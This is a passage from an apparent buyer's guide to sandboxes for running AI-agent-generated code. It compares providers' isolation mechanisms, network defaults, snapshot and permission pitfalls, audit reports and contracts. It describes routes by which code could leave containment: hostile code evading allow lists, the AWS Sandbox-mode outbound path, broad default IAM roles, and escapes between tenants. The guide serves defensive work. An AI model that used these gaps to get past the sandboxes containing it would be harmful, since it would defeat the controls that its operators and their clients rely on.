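Storage drivers can also weaken the sandbox boundary. Kubernetes uses them to attach storage volumes, and some run outside the sandbox with extensive rights over the host. Google warns that a flaw in one of these drivers could let an attacker compromise the whole server, and recommends running them with as few permissions as possible. A customer who installs an extra driver on GKE takes on this risk, which the provider would bear on a managed service.

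#### Who patches what

Customers who install gVisor on EKS themselves have the most to maintain. Amazon's standard server images do not include gVisor, according to DevOpsCube's *How to Set Up gVisor on AWS EKS*, so the customer adds it with a script that runs when each new server starts. If the script is missing, a pod that requests gVisor waits instead of starting, so the untrusted code never runs without its sandbox.

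An outdated version gives no such warning, since a pod starts normally even if its gVisor is a year old. Amazon isn't responsible for updating gVisor, so the firm would have to watch for security fixes and replace its servers whenever one came out. Even specialists neglect such updates, as the old Firecracker build in E2B's self-hosted version shows.

The table shows how the main duties are split between the platform and the customer for three kinds of cluster. Where the platform's duty depends on a paid option, such as EKS Auto Mode, the customer should confirm what the option includes.

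| Duty | GKE Sandbox | Nitro Sandboxes on EKS | gVisor installed on EKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the hypervisor beneath the server | Google | AWS | AWS |
| Supply fixes for the sandbox software | Google | AWS for the hypervisor; ask about the sandbox's kernel | gVisor's developers |
| Get those fixes onto the servers | Usually Google, through automatic upgrades; the customer where it has turned them off | AWS for the hypervisor; ask about the rest | Customer |
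| Request a sandbox for each pod | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Restrict outgoing traffic | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Limit each pod's memory and processor use | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer has to request a sandbox for every pod. If they forget the line that does this, untrusted code runs in an ordinary container. A rule that rejects any pod without the right runtime would catch this mistake better than a review by colleagues. Resource limits are also easy to forget. Google recommends setting them on every sandboxed container, because a faulty or hostile program could otherwise use so much memory or processor time that other programs on the server fail.

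Cross points out that a Nitro Sandbox does not stop an agent from contacting outside servers, so the customer also needs network rules. Cross also reports that the usual Kubernetes command for running programs inside a pod still works with Nitro Sandboxes. The command helps with repairs, but any employee with permission to use it could read a client's spreadsheet in a running sandbox, so the firm should know who has that permission.

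A managed service seems the better choice for the firm unless a client forbids sharing hosts with strangers. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who calculated that the smallest Lambda MicroVM costs $3.03 for a full day. At that rate, the firm's 600 daily sandboxes would cost about $13 a day if each ran for ten minutes, or 100 hours altogether. Even an hour a week of an engineer's time patching a cluster would probably cost more than the firm would save on servers.

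### The cloud platforms compared

This table is current as of early December 2026, except where a cell has its own date. It has the same columns as the table for the specialist providers, and the entries in the sharing column again follow mostly from the mechanism. BestHub is the source for AgentCore Code Interpreter, InfoQ for Azure and Docker, and VibeReference and Northflank for Vercel's mechanism.

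| Provider | Default mechanism | Other options | With a GPU | What sandboxes on one host share | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | MicroVM | To confirm | To confirm | The hypervisor and the processor | Does each session get its own microVM? What remains after the timeout? |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM (June) | None listed | None listed | KVM, the host's kernel beneath it, and the processor | Do customers take turns on a core? How long does a suspended sandbox last? |
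| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | Ordinary container, unless the customer opts in | Virtual machine on the Nitro hypervisor, in isolated or confidential mode (November) | None | The Nitro hypervisor, the parent server's input and output, and the processor; the neighbors are the customer's own | What does Firecracker do, if anything? Who patches the sandbox's kernel? Does the cap count idle threads? |
| Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions | Hyper-V microVM (June) | To confirm | To confirm | Hyper-V and the processor | How long does a session last, and what persists? Do customers share cores? |
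| Google GKE Sandbox | Ordinary container, unless the pod requests a sandbox | gVisor, or a microVM on Cloud Hypervisor | gVisor only, on certain models | gVisor: the host's kernel through limited calls, and any GPU driver. MicroVM: KVM and the host's kernel beneath it. Both: the processor; the neighbors are the customer's own | Which runtime does each pod request? Are automatic upgrades on, and how soon do fixes arrive? |
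| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Virtual machine with a container inside (August) | None listed | To confirm | The hypervisor and the processor | Which hypervisor is running, and which version? Do customers share cores? |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | To confirm | None | KVM, the host's kernel beneath it, and the processor | Does Vercel confirm the mechanism? Which Firecracker version is running? |
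| Docker Cloud Sandboxes | MicroVM (September) | To confirm | To confirm | The hypervisor and the processor | Which hypervisor is running? Who operates the physical machines? |

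## Check the defaults and exceptions in the guarantee

Dreadnode warns that isolating a sandbox's memory and files does not isolate its network, and this applies to other providers too. Modal, for example, applies the same network controls to both of its runtimes, so switching from gVisor to a virtual machine does not change where the code can connect.

A provider's isolation claim can therefore be true even when data leaves by a route the claim doesn't cover. The firm with 40 clients has to check the network, public addresses, storage, links between sandboxes, snapshots and cloud permissions separately, starting with the defaults that apply when its program doesn't set an option.

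### Most sandboxes can contact the whole internet

E2B, Modal and Vercel all leave egress (network traffic out of a sandbox) open by default. They do so because, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains, agents often have to fetch code, install packages or query a database, and cutting them off completely makes much of that work impractical. But this default is wrong for the firm, which wants each sandbox to reach only one client's sales system and an approved source of Python packages.

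At E2B, one option (`allow_internet_access=False`) turns outgoing access off. To allow two destinations, the firm would list them and add a rule that denies everything else. E2B's *Internet access* documents some exceptions to such lists:

- Rules that name a domain, such as `example.com`, work only for ordinary web traffic on two standard ports. Other traffic needs rules based on numerical addresses.
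- If the list contains any domain, E2B also leaves one public name server reachable so that the sandbox can look up addresses.
- Many websites share servers with others, so allowing one name may also open a path to other sites on the same servers. E2B suggests dedicated servers, or a proxy that the customer runs, for stricter control.

Daytona restricts egress by default on account Tiers 1 and 2 but leaves it open on Tier 3 and above. If the firm tried Daytona on Tier 1 and went live on Tier 3, its clients would not get the restriction it saw in the trial, even though its code had not changed. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* lists settings that override the default for each sandbox, and the firm should use one of them whatever its tier.

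Daytona's default policy keeps package registries and other "essential services" reachable on every tier. On Tiers 3 and 4, a sandbox's own allow list or full block cuts off those services too. Daytona promises this only for those two tiers, so a customer on a lower tier should ask whether a "blocked" sandbox can still reach a registry.

#### Modal's marketing and its API reference

Modal's pages appear to disagree about whether sandboxes have network access by default. Modal's *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes*, which cites usage figures from October 2026, says "Sandboxes start with no network access" and adds that customers then enable the connections they need. In Modal's API reference, *Sandbox*, `block_network` is off by default, and every address is permitted unless the customer sets an allow list. Modal's networking guide agrees with the API reference.

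Just before the disputed sentence, Modal writes that network isolation "should be the default configuration", so it may have meant both sentences as general advice. But a buyer reading about sandboxes on Modal's website could easily take them as describing Modal's product. The API reference is the page to rely on, because it lists the value the software uses when a programmer omits the option.

The networking guide also calls Modal's sandboxes "secure-by-default", but its definition of that phrase leaves out outgoing traffic.

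The table lists the defaults as of early December 2026. It includes Google Cloud's *Agent Engine Code Execution*, a sandbox service for agents that offers no network access.

| Product | Outgoing access by default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Open | `allow_internet_access=False`, or allow and deny lists |
| Modal | Open to any public address | `block_network=True`, or allow lists |
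| Daytona, Tiers 1 and 2 | Restricted; essential services reachable | Further limits for each sandbox |
| Daytona, Tier 3 and above | Open | `network_block_all=True`, or an allow list |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | A network policy |
| Google Agent Engine Code Execution | None | None listed |

#### Allow lists vary in strength

Providers can enforce an "allow list" very differently. Modal checks the name of the site that the code asks for and looks up that site's address itself, so the code cannot claim one destination and connect to another. Union.ai, whose platform runs data and AI workflows, warns in *Networking* that hostile code can get around its allow lists, and tells customers with untrusted code to block the network entirely and copy in the data first. This unusually frank warning would rule out Union.ai's allow list for the firm, since the firm doesn't know what code the model will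 write.

Changing the rules during a session is useful but easy to get wrong. Vercel suggests installing packages first and removing access to the registry before generated code runs. Modal can narrow a running sandbox's access in this way only if the customer set the same kind of allow list when creating it. At E2B, each update replaces all the earlier rules, so an update that adds one site but omits the deny rule removes the deny rule.

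Network rules also don't move with a program from one provider to another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs its tests with a tool called Hawk, which can use several kinds of sandbox. METR documents the network guarantees for Hawk's default sandbox, a Kubernetes cluster, and warns that they don't apply to Modal and other providers, where protection depends on how the provider and the user have configured it.

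### Public addresses

An agent may start a web server in its sandbox, for example to display an interactive chart. Daytona gives such a server a preview URL, a web address that leads into the sandbox. By default, a visitor needs a token or a signed link to open it. If the customer creates the sandbox with the `public` flag, anyone with the address can open it.

A programmer at the firm might set that flag so that a client can open a chart without logging in. The flag applies to the whole sandbox, so it seems to make every preview in it public, including any that the model's code starts later. A signed link would suit the firm better because it covers one port and expires.

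Modal opens no ports unless the customer lists them. The customer can restrict incoming connections to certain addresses, such as a client's office network, but Modal does not enforce that restriction on ports listed as unencrypted, so those accept connections from anywhere. A firm that wrote "office network only" in its isolation claim would need to add "encrypted ports only".

Some of these choices are final. A customer can change E2B's public-access setting only by creating a new sandbox.

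### Shared volumes

Deno, which makes a JavaScript runtime and also sells microVM sandboxes, wipes a sandbox's disk when the sandbox ends. Customers have to attach a volume to each sandbox that needs one, and they can make the volume read-only.

Read-only access matters even when the shared files aren't secret. Suppose the firm keeps helper scripts on one volume and attaches it to every client's sandbox. If the volume is writable, code in client A's sandbox could alter a script that client B's sandbox later runs. The altered script would have access to client B's spreadsheet, even though neither sandbox had accessed the other's memory or disk. The firm should attach shared material as read-only and update it from its own servers.

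### Linked sandboxes and shared services

Daytona's sandboxes do not share a network by default. A customer can create a shared network with the `linked_sandbox` option, which joins a new "child" sandbox to an existing parent. Sandboxes in the group can then contact each other by name, but sandboxes outside it cannot reach them. This is useful for an agent that needs a database alongside its program. Daytona also places linked sandboxes on the same host.

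The JavaScript edition of Modal's *Sandbox* describes a broader option, `i6pn`, which gives sandboxes a private network where those in the same workspace can address each other directly. The firm's 40 clients would all share one workspace. Before turning this option on, the firm should ask whether Modal can limit the network to one client's sandboxes. If not, the firm should give each client a separate workspace or leave the option off.

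Sandboxes with no link between them can still share a service, and OpenAI's account of its July 2026 incident shows that a shared service can undo their separation. If the firm ran its own approved source of Python packages, that source would be a shared service, because all 600 of the day's sandboxes would connect to it. Sandboxes should be able to download packages from it but never upload or change them, and the server should hold no client data or passwords.

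### Snapshots

A snapshot may preserve a sandbox's files without preserving its restrictions. Upstash, a database company that sells sandboxes called boxes, documents that a box restored from a snapshot does not inherit the original's network policy, and that the default policy allows all outgoing traffic. If the firm blocked a box's network, saved a snapshot and later restored it without passing the policy again, client A's files would be in a box with open internet access. The firm can prevent this by creating and restoring boxes through one function that always passes the policy.

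Snapshots can also keep data longer than a customer expects. Modal keeps a file-system snapshot for 30 days by default, and the `ttl` option changes that period. If the firm saved one snapshot for each of its 600 daily sandboxes, it would store about 18,000 copies of client files at any time. With a one-day limit, it would store about 600. Setting `ttl` to `None` keeps a snapshot indefinitely, but a programmer could easily think it means "keep nothing".

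Modal has an experimental feature that encrypts snapshots of a single directory with a key that the customer supplies and Modal doesn't keep. This could let the customer make a client's saved files unreadable by destroying the key.

### Attached cloud permissions

Code in a sandbox may also have permissions in the customer's cloud account. Modal does not give a sandbox an identity token by default. If a customer turns on `include_oidc_identity_token`, the code can prove to AWS or Google Cloud which sandbox it is running in, and then do whatever the customer has allowed that identity to do.

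AWS supplies a ready-made AgentCore Code Interpreter with the most restrictive settings. A customer who creates a custom interpreter chooses its role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account, and code in that interpreter can do anything the role permits.

Default permissions can be far too broad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March 2026 that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could include read access to every S3 storage bucket in the account and full access to its DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. If the firm had used that role, code analyzing client A's spreadsheet could have read the files of all 40 clients from S3 without escaping its microVM.

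A narrower role doesn't entirely solve the problem, because AWS attaches the role to the interpreter, and many sessions can use one interpreter. If the role allows access to the folder with all the clients' files, any client's session can open that folder. The firm could create 40 interpreters, each with its own role, but it would probably be simpler to give one interpreter no access to client files and have the firm's own program send each session the spreadsheet it needs.

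Narrow roles also limit the damage when something else fails, because stolen credentials give an attacker only the permissions of the role behind them. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported flaws in AWS's software kit for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands in sandboxes and reach AWS credentials. Customers should ask AWS which version of the kit contains the fixes.

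### How "no external access" became "limited external network access"

The Code Interpreter's network setting also shows how a provider can change a guarantee by rewording a phrase. A customer who creates a custom interpreter picks one of three network modes. Public mode gives the sandbox internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, the customer's private network inside AWS. Sandbox mode is the simpler of the two restricted modes.

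AWS originally advertised Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust. The archived AWS page that BeyondTrust links to has a slightly different phrase, "isolated environment with no external access". Either phrase would have led the firm to believe that a spreadsheet could not leave the sandbox.

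On 1 September 2025, BeyondTrust reported to AWS that some outbound traffic could still leave a sandbox in this mode, carrying data with it. AWS reproduced the result within three days and deployed a fix on 1 November. On 17 November, it told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December, it decided to change the description instead of the product. AWS promised "limited external network access" in the new text and called the behavior intended.

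BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. According to its timeline, AWS closed the path on 15 April, and BeyondTrust confirmed in a 22 April update at the top of its post that data can no longer leave that way. Further down, BeyondTrust left in its earlier statement that AWS had decided against a fix, so anyone who skips the update will think the path is still open.

BeyondTrust praised AWS for using Firecracker microVMs and noted that some competitors offer weaker isolation. A buyer who had checked only the isolation mechanism would have found no problem.

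#### A failed guarantee or a documentation error?

AWS's position was that the service worked as designed and the text needed correcting. This has some merit, because customers wanted Sandbox mode to read and write files in S3, and AWS's documentation had shown since the product's release that it could. "No external access" was therefore wrong from the start, and a careful reader could have noticed.

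Others thought AWS had broken its promise. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, as saying that the isolation had "failed at the most fundamental layer". AWS's actions partly support this view. It gave the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is high for a documentation error, and it tried to fix the product before it rewrote the documentation.

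The April repair makes it easier to decide between them. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirmed that the repair closed the reported path while S3 still worked, and noted that the permitted S3 access reaches storage outside the customer's account by design. So S3 access was a documentation error, but the rest of the opening was a failed guarantee, because S3 didn't need it. The difference hardly matters to a customer who had relied on the original description, because their data had a way out for most of seven and a half months, and AWS decided to correct the description only after nearly four months.

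#### The wording in December 2026

As of early December 2026, AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes Sandbox mode as an "environment with limited external network access". AWS's *Resource management* adds that this access is to AWS services and that code can use S3 for data. Neither page specifies whose S3 storage the code can reach, which is what the firm would most need to know.

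AWS itself doesn't treat Sandbox mode as private. Its automatic check of customers' settings, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode, so only VPC mode passes.

In its response to BeyondTrust, AWS said VPC mode provides "complete network isolation", which is close to the phrase it had just withdrawn for Sandbox mode. Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* found on 26 April 2026 that some traffic could still leave in VPC mode unless the customer added a separate filter. AWS does say that the mode needs extra configuration, so a buyer should write down which configuration AWS assumes when it calls the isolation "complete".

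The firm should also save a dated copy of every page it relies on. After AWS changed its text, a customer without a copy would have struggled to show what AWS had promised in September.

### Questions for any provider

The answers belong in the settings and exceptions rows of the five-part claim, with the date and each option's exact name. The firm can then test the settings from inside its own sandboxes.

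1. What can a sandbox contact if our program sets no network option? Does the answer depend on our account tier, the region or the type of sandbox?
2. When we block all outgoing traffic, what can still leave? Please include address lookups, package registries and your own storage services.
3. Did you design your allow lists to stop hostile code, or only to guide code that cooperates? Which kinds of traffic do they miss?
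4. If we change the rules on a running sandbox, do the new ones add to the old ones or replace them?
5. Who can open a sandbox's public address by default, and can we close it after the sandbox has started?
6. Can we attach a volume as read-only, and limit it to one client's folder?
7. Which options let sandboxes contact each other, and do those options cover a chosen group or our whole account?
8. Which services do all our sandboxes share, and can code in one sandbox change what another receives from them?
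9. Does a restored snapshot keep its network rules, secrets and public-access setting? When do you delete it?
10. Which cloud permissions does a sandbox receive by default, and can we set them separately for each end user?
11. When you change the wording of a guarantee, or the default behind it, how will you tell us?

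## Read the audit reports, contracts and testing rules

A provider's documentation can supply the first four parts of an isolation claim. For the fifth part, the evidence, providers usually offer a SOC 2 Type II report and a penetration-test report, in which hired security testers describe how they tried to break in. The contract determines whether the firm with 40 clients may run its own tests, and what it can recover if client A's code reads client B's files.

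### What a SOC 2 Type II report contains

SOC 2 auditors work from the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), published by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four categories in the title to add, as Vercel explains in a guide to its own audit.

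The SOC 2 criteria are broad goals, such as protecting systems against outside threats. Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) says they do not define the controls a company must have. Each company writes its own controls, and the auditor checks those. The AICPA also lists "points of focus" under each criterion, but Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) says a company's controls need not address every one. Two sandbox providers can therefore both pass with very different controls, and one may have none that mention tenants.

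Most providers share their reports only under a nondisclosure agreement, but Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) is public. Although Iterative sells data tools for machine learning, not sandboxes, its report has the usual parts.

| Part | In Iterative's report | What the firm should look for in a sandbox provider's |
|---|---|---|
| Services in scope | One product, Studio | The sandbox product by name, and the runtime the firm will use |
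| Audit period | 9 September to 9 December 2024; the auditor signed on 25 March 2025 | A longer period that ended recently |
| System description | The company's own account of its infrastructure, staff, procedures, incidents and recent changes | How the provider separates tenants, who can log in to a host, and how soon fixes arrive |
| Subcontractors left out | AWS | The cloud platform that owns the hosts |
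| Controls expected of the customer | Decide who gets API keys; review access regularly | Settings the firm must choose, such as network rules |
| Controls, tests and results | Each control, with the auditor's test and the result beside it | Controls on sandboxes or tenants, and any result other than "No exceptions noted" |

The system description must include the company's principal commitments to its customers, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). These commitments deserve a close look because the auditor judges the controls against them. Iterative's include encryption, limits on users' access and regular penetration tests. If a sandbox provider's commitments don't include keeping tenants apart, the auditor may have had little reason to examine whether it does so.

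The auditor concluded that Iterative's controls met its commitments, provided that AWS and Iterative's customers also carried out the controls expected of them. The auditor did not check those controls. An audit of a sandbox provider could likewise leave out the physical servers and the hypervisor under its rented machines.

Comparing one part of a report with another also helps. Iterative disclosed that it had moved some of its computing to Google Cloud within the past year, but its list of subcontractors' duties covers only AWS. The work that moved may have belonged to a product outside the audit, but a customer would have to ask to find out.

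Some controls go untested, so they neither pass nor fail. The auditor did not test Iterative's control on vetting new suppliers, because no suppliers joined during those three months. A sandbox provider's procedure for handling an escape could also go untested if nobody detected an escape during the audit period.

### Why a provider can pass without anyone attacking the sandbox

Iterative's auditor used four kinds of test: asking staff about a control, inspecting documents and settings, watching the control in use, and performing it again. None of these involves trying to defeat the control.

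Iterative, for example, had a control requiring an outside company to penetration-test its production systems at least once a year. The auditor checked this by reading the testers' report, and noted that it had no critical or high-risk findings. But in the audit report's system description, Iterative wrote that a penetration test was "currently ongoing" and that repairs were in progress. Both statements could be true if the remaining flaws were minor, but a reader would need the testers' report to confirm that.

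METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is closer to the subject because it covers a platform that tests AI models in what METR describes as "secure, sandboxed environments". The controls include background checks, quarterly reviews of staff access, firewalls and a segmented network. None of them mentions sandbox boundaries or escape attempts, and METR left its developers' sandboxes out of scope. METR commits to penetration tests but lists no control that requires them. Only METR's staff use the platform, so separating customers matters less than it would for E2B. Because the report is Type 1, the auditor assessed the design of the controls on a single date, not whether they worked over time.

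A SOC 2 audit is better at showing whether a company did routine work all year, which a one-day attack can't show. METR, for example, says it installs critical security fixes within three days and other fixes within seven. If a sandbox provider had a similar control, a Type II auditor could compare when some fixes were released with when the provider installed them. That would be good evidence on patching, which providers rarely document in public.

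### How to read E2B's documents

As of September 2026, E2B explained how to get each document:

- The bridge letter is open to anyone at E2B's Trust Center. It covers the time between the end of the last audit period and the next report.
- The SOC 2 Type II report and the penetration-test report require a request and an NDA.
- The list of subprocessors (other companies that handle customers' data) and a completed security questionnaire come by email.

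The firm can start with the bridge letter, which should give the dates of the last audit period. The provider normally writes this letter itself, so the firm should treat it as the provider's statement and not as further auditing. A letter that covers two months is reassuring enough, but if it covers ten, the audit evidence is old.

In the full report, the firm should first look for the control that covers microVM isolation. E2B lists "per-sandbox microVM isolation" among the safeguards that it says an auditor independently tested under SOC 2 Type II, so the report should include that control and describe the test. The auditor may have inspected the settings that start each sandbox, or watched an engineer start one. Either test would help confirm that E2B uses microVMs as documented, which an outsider can't easily see, but wouldn't show that a microVM can withstand a skilled attacker.

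E2B also assigns some duties to others. Its sandboxes run on Google's cloud, so the firm should check whether the audit excluded Google and, if so, read Google's report as well. E2B expects customers to handle some controls themselves, which may include turning off public access to a sandbox. If the firm hasn't put one of these controls in place, the auditor's favorable opinion doesn't cover the resulting gap. When E2B's software and control plane run in a customer's cloud, E2B's report covers them but not the customer's cloud account.

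Before signing the NDA, the firm should ask whether it may show the report to its own clients, since they will probably ask for it.

#### ISO 27001 and HIPAA

Unlike SOC 2, ISO 27001 is a certification, but it covers how a company manages information security, not the strength of any one isolation boundary. HIPAA, the American law on health data, has no official certificate, as E2B notes. E2B says customers must not send it protected health information without a signed Business Associate Agreement, a contract on handling such data, and it signs these only on Enterprise plans.

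### Check the scope at the source

A company's valid SOC 2 report may not cover the product a customer wants. Blaxel, a competing sandbox provider, writes in *The top AI sandbox platforms for secure code execution in 2026* that Cloudflare's SOC 2 scope does not list Containers, the service beneath its sandboxes, and that Vercel does not state whether its report covers Vercel Sandbox.

Blaxel is right about Cloudflare, at least as of April 2026. The services listed in Cloudflare's *SOC 2* then included Workers and Durable Objects, which its sandboxes rely on, but not Containers or Sandboxes. The audit therefore covered parts of the system that manages the sandboxes, but the list did not include the service that runs the untrusted code.

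The omission may be temporary. Cloudflare says it adds new services to its audits on an annual cycle. Cloudflare (2022) listed its storage service R2 as out of scope, but R2 was in scope by April 2026. A buyer should check the current list, then confirm it against the audit report. As of October, customers could download the report from their dashboard, according to Cloudflare's *SOC 2 Type II*.

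Blaxel is also right about Vercel, whose guide to the audit describes the scope by category (security, confidentiality and availability) and does not mention Sandbox. Vercel's *Trust Center*, as of November, names the auditor, Schellman, and the latest period, 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, but not the products. A report on the whole platform could still include Sandbox, and the system description should show whether it does. In Vercel's favor, there are no gaps between its last four audit periods.

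Blaxel's claims about competitors have not always been reliable. In July 2026, Blaxel's *6 Best SOC 2 compliant sandbox providers* said it could not confirm any SOC 2 report for E2B from official sources, and called this a "disqualifying gap" for buyers who require one. By September, E2B's own page offered a Type II report, and Blaxel's newer comparison lists it. Blaxel may have missed the report in July, or E2B may have published the page later. Either way, a buyer who relied on the July article in September would have ruled out E2B for a reason that no longer applied.

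Modal reports in *Best microVM Sandboxes for AI Code Execution in 2026* that it has completed a SOC 2 Type II audit. Blaxel adds that the audit found no deviations, which the firm can check in the results column. The dates matter more for Modal because its virtual machine became an ordinary setting only on 28 September 2026. An audit period that ended that summer would cover it only as an early test version, if at all.

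| Provider | What it offers | Is the sandbox in scope? | How to get the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (September) | SOC 2 Type II report, bridge letter, penetration-test report | E2B says the auditor tested microVM isolation; confirm in the report | Trust Center, under NDA; the bridge letter is public |
| Modal (October) | SOC 2 Type II audit | Ask, for both gVisor and the virtual machine | Ask Modal |
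| Daytona (November) | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and HIPAA, according to Blaxel | Ask, for both containers and virtual machines | Daytona's Trust Center |
| Cloudflare (April, except access) | SOC 2 Type II report, quarterly bridge letters | Containers and Sandboxes not on the list | Dashboard (October), under NDA |
| Vercel (November) | SOC 2 Type II report, penetration-test reports, ISO 27001 certificate | Not stated | On request, on Pro and Enterprise plans |

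Google Cloud's *SOC 2* also lists the services in scope by name. A buyer considering one of Google's sandboxes can check whether it is listed, and an E2B customer can look for the Google services that E2B uses.

### What a useful penetration-test report states

A penetration test comes closer to answering the firm's question because testers attack the provider's systems, but which systems they attack varies widely. Iterative's control called for a "network and application" test, a common phrase that may cover only the website, the API and internet-facing servers. A sandbox provider could commission a test like that every year without asking anyone to try to escape from a sandbox.

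Suppose two providers each send the firm a report with no critical findings. For the first, testers spent five days examining the login page and the API from outside. For the second, two specialists spent 20 days running code as administrator inside a sandbox and trying to reach a second customer account. Only the second report gives much evidence about isolation, although both providers could advertise the same result.

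The firm can tell them apart from a few details:

- **Version.** The report should give the dates of the test and the versions of the isolation software and the host's kernel. It should also name the class of sandbox, because a test of Daytona's virtual machines wouldn't cover its default containers.
- **Starting access.** An agent's code starts inside the sandbox, so the testers should have started there too. Access to the provider's source code would have let them find more in the same time.
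- **Days spent.** Looking for a new flaw in Firecracker or gVisor is slow, specialized work. A week is probably enough to find mistakes in the provider's settings, but not to say much about the hypervisor.
- **What the testers attempted.** The report should state whether they tried to escape to the host and whether they tried to reach another customer's sandboxes, snapshots and volumes through the API. "No findings" means little if nobody tried.
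- **Repairs.** The testers should have come back to confirm that the provider fixed what they found.

Access between tenants is worth testing separately because one tenant may be able to reach another without escaping the sandbox. For example, a tester who attacked only the sandbox boundary would have missed Daytona's notification flaw.

If a provider will share only a summary, the firm can ask for a letter from the testers that answers these points.

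### Rules on customers' own tests

A customer who doubts the reports may want to test the sandbox directly, but the contract may forbid it. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024), last modified on 4 December 2024, prohibits customers from assessing, probing, monitoring, scanning or testing the vulnerability of any part of the service, and the clause includes no exception. E2B's security FAQ, however, says the terms prohibit testing without prior written consent, and it asks customers to contact the company before running any test.

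Taken literally, the ban might cover even a harmless check of the firm's own settings, such as testing whether a sandbox can reach a website the firm meant to block. E2B would probably not object, but its terms let it suspend an account without notice. To remove the doubt, the firm could email E2B and ask for confirmation that the firm may check its own settings from inside its own sandboxes.

For anything more aggressive, the consent should state the accounts, the dates, the permitted methods and the person to call if something breaks. It should also state what testers must do if they find another customer's data, which is normally to stop at once and report it. Because E2B rents its machines from Google, the firm should also ask whether the test needs Google's permission.

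The large cloud platforms publish standing policies on customer testing. These policies usually let customers test what they have built on the platform but not the shared infrastructure underneath, so they usually don't permit attempts to escape the sandbox. The firm should check whether the policy treats its chosen sandbox product as something the customer built or as shared infrastructure.

**Bug bounties.** A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. It can add to the evidence if its rules explicitly include sandbox escapes and access between tenants, and if the reward is large enough to interest specialists. E2B gives an address for reporting vulnerabilities but mentions no bounty on its security page or in that FAQ. Edera, which sells isolation software, says in its *Trust Center* that it takes reports seriously but doesn't take part in a bounty program. The hired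 testers' report matters more when there is no bounty, though the lack of one isn't a sign of neglect in a small company.

### What the firm could recover after a failure

In its December 2024 terms, E2B disclaims the isolation claim on its security page. It provides the service "as is" and does not guarantee that the service will be secure or that the content of its website is accurate. Such terms are common among software companies, but they mean the firm should not assume it could enforce a claim on the website.

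The terms also limit E2B's total liability to what the customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the first incident, or $1,000 if it paid nothing. At the prices Blaxel quotes for E2B, a small sandbox costs about $0.083 an hour and the Pro plan adds $150 a month. If the firm's 600 daily sandboxes each ran for ten minutes, it would pay about $4,800 a year. If a leak then exposed all 40 clients, the firm could recover at most about $120 per client. If the leak happened after a month, the limit on the total would be about $400. The terms separately exclude lost profits and damage to reputation, which would probably be the firm's largest losses.

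Three other clauses could surprise the firm:

- The customer must cover E2B against claims from third parties that arise from its use of the service, except to the extent that they result *exclusively* from E2B's own negligence. If a client sued E2B over a leak that was partly the firm's fault, the firm might have to pay E2B's costs.
- The customer may not store or transmit malicious programs. A firm that rents sandboxes because it can't predict what a model will write can hardly promise this.
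- The customer may not develop third-party applications that interact with the service without written consent. E2B presumably doesn't mean the agents it sells sandboxes for, but the data-analysis assistant seems to fit the description.

These are E2B's standard terms. E2B invites customers in its FAQ to ask about changes to them, and it sets uptime and support terms in a separate Enterprise agreement. Before negotiating, the firm should check whether E2B has revised the standard terms since December 2024.

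#### Notice of incidents

The firm has to hear about a leak before it can warn its clients. Vercel publishes security incidents in a public bulletin, including one from April 2026. This is good practice, but it doesn't oblige Vercel to notify a particular customer by a deadline. European law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to report it to the regulator, so the firm would want to hear from its provider within a day or two.

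The contract also has to define an incident. A provider might not count a sandbox escape if it found no sign that anyone had read customer data, but the customer would still want to know. A narrow definition also wouldn't have covered AWS's rewording of its Code Interpreter promise, so customers need a separate right to be told when a provider changes its promises.

### Documents and clauses to request before signing

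The documents cost a provider little to send:

1. The complete SOC 2 Type II report, with the auditor's tests and results, and the latest bridge letter.
2. Written confirmation that the audit covers the exact product, runtime and type of deployment the firm will use.
3. The latest penetration-test report, or a letter from the testers with the details above.
4. The list of subprocessors, and the SOC 2 report of the company that owns the hosts.
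5. A completed security questionnaire that states the version of the isolation software and how soon security fixes arrive.
6. The provider's certificate of liability insurance, which E2B offers through its Trust Center. It shows whether the provider could pay a large claim, but doesn't raise the cap.

The clauses are harder to get, and a customer paying $4,800 a year has little bargaining power. The first three cost a provider least, so the firm should press for those:

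1. Permission to check its own settings from inside its own sandboxes, and a procedure for requesting deeper tests.
2. Notice of any incident within a fixed number of hours, including an escape with no confirmed data loss.
3. Notice before the provider changes the isolation mechanism, a security default or the wording of a guarantee, with the right to leave without a penalty.
4. The isolation claim itself, written into the contract with its settings and exceptions, and covering the firm's end users as well as the provider's other customers.
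5. A higher liability cap for leaks of confidential data, ideally a fixed sum and not a multiple of the fees.
6. An exception to the ban on malicious programs for code that a model or an end user writes inside a sandbox.

If the provider refuses the last three, the firm should promise its clients no more than the provider has promised the firm, and ask its insurer whether its policy covers a supplier's failure.

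## Test the boundary from inside your own sandboxes

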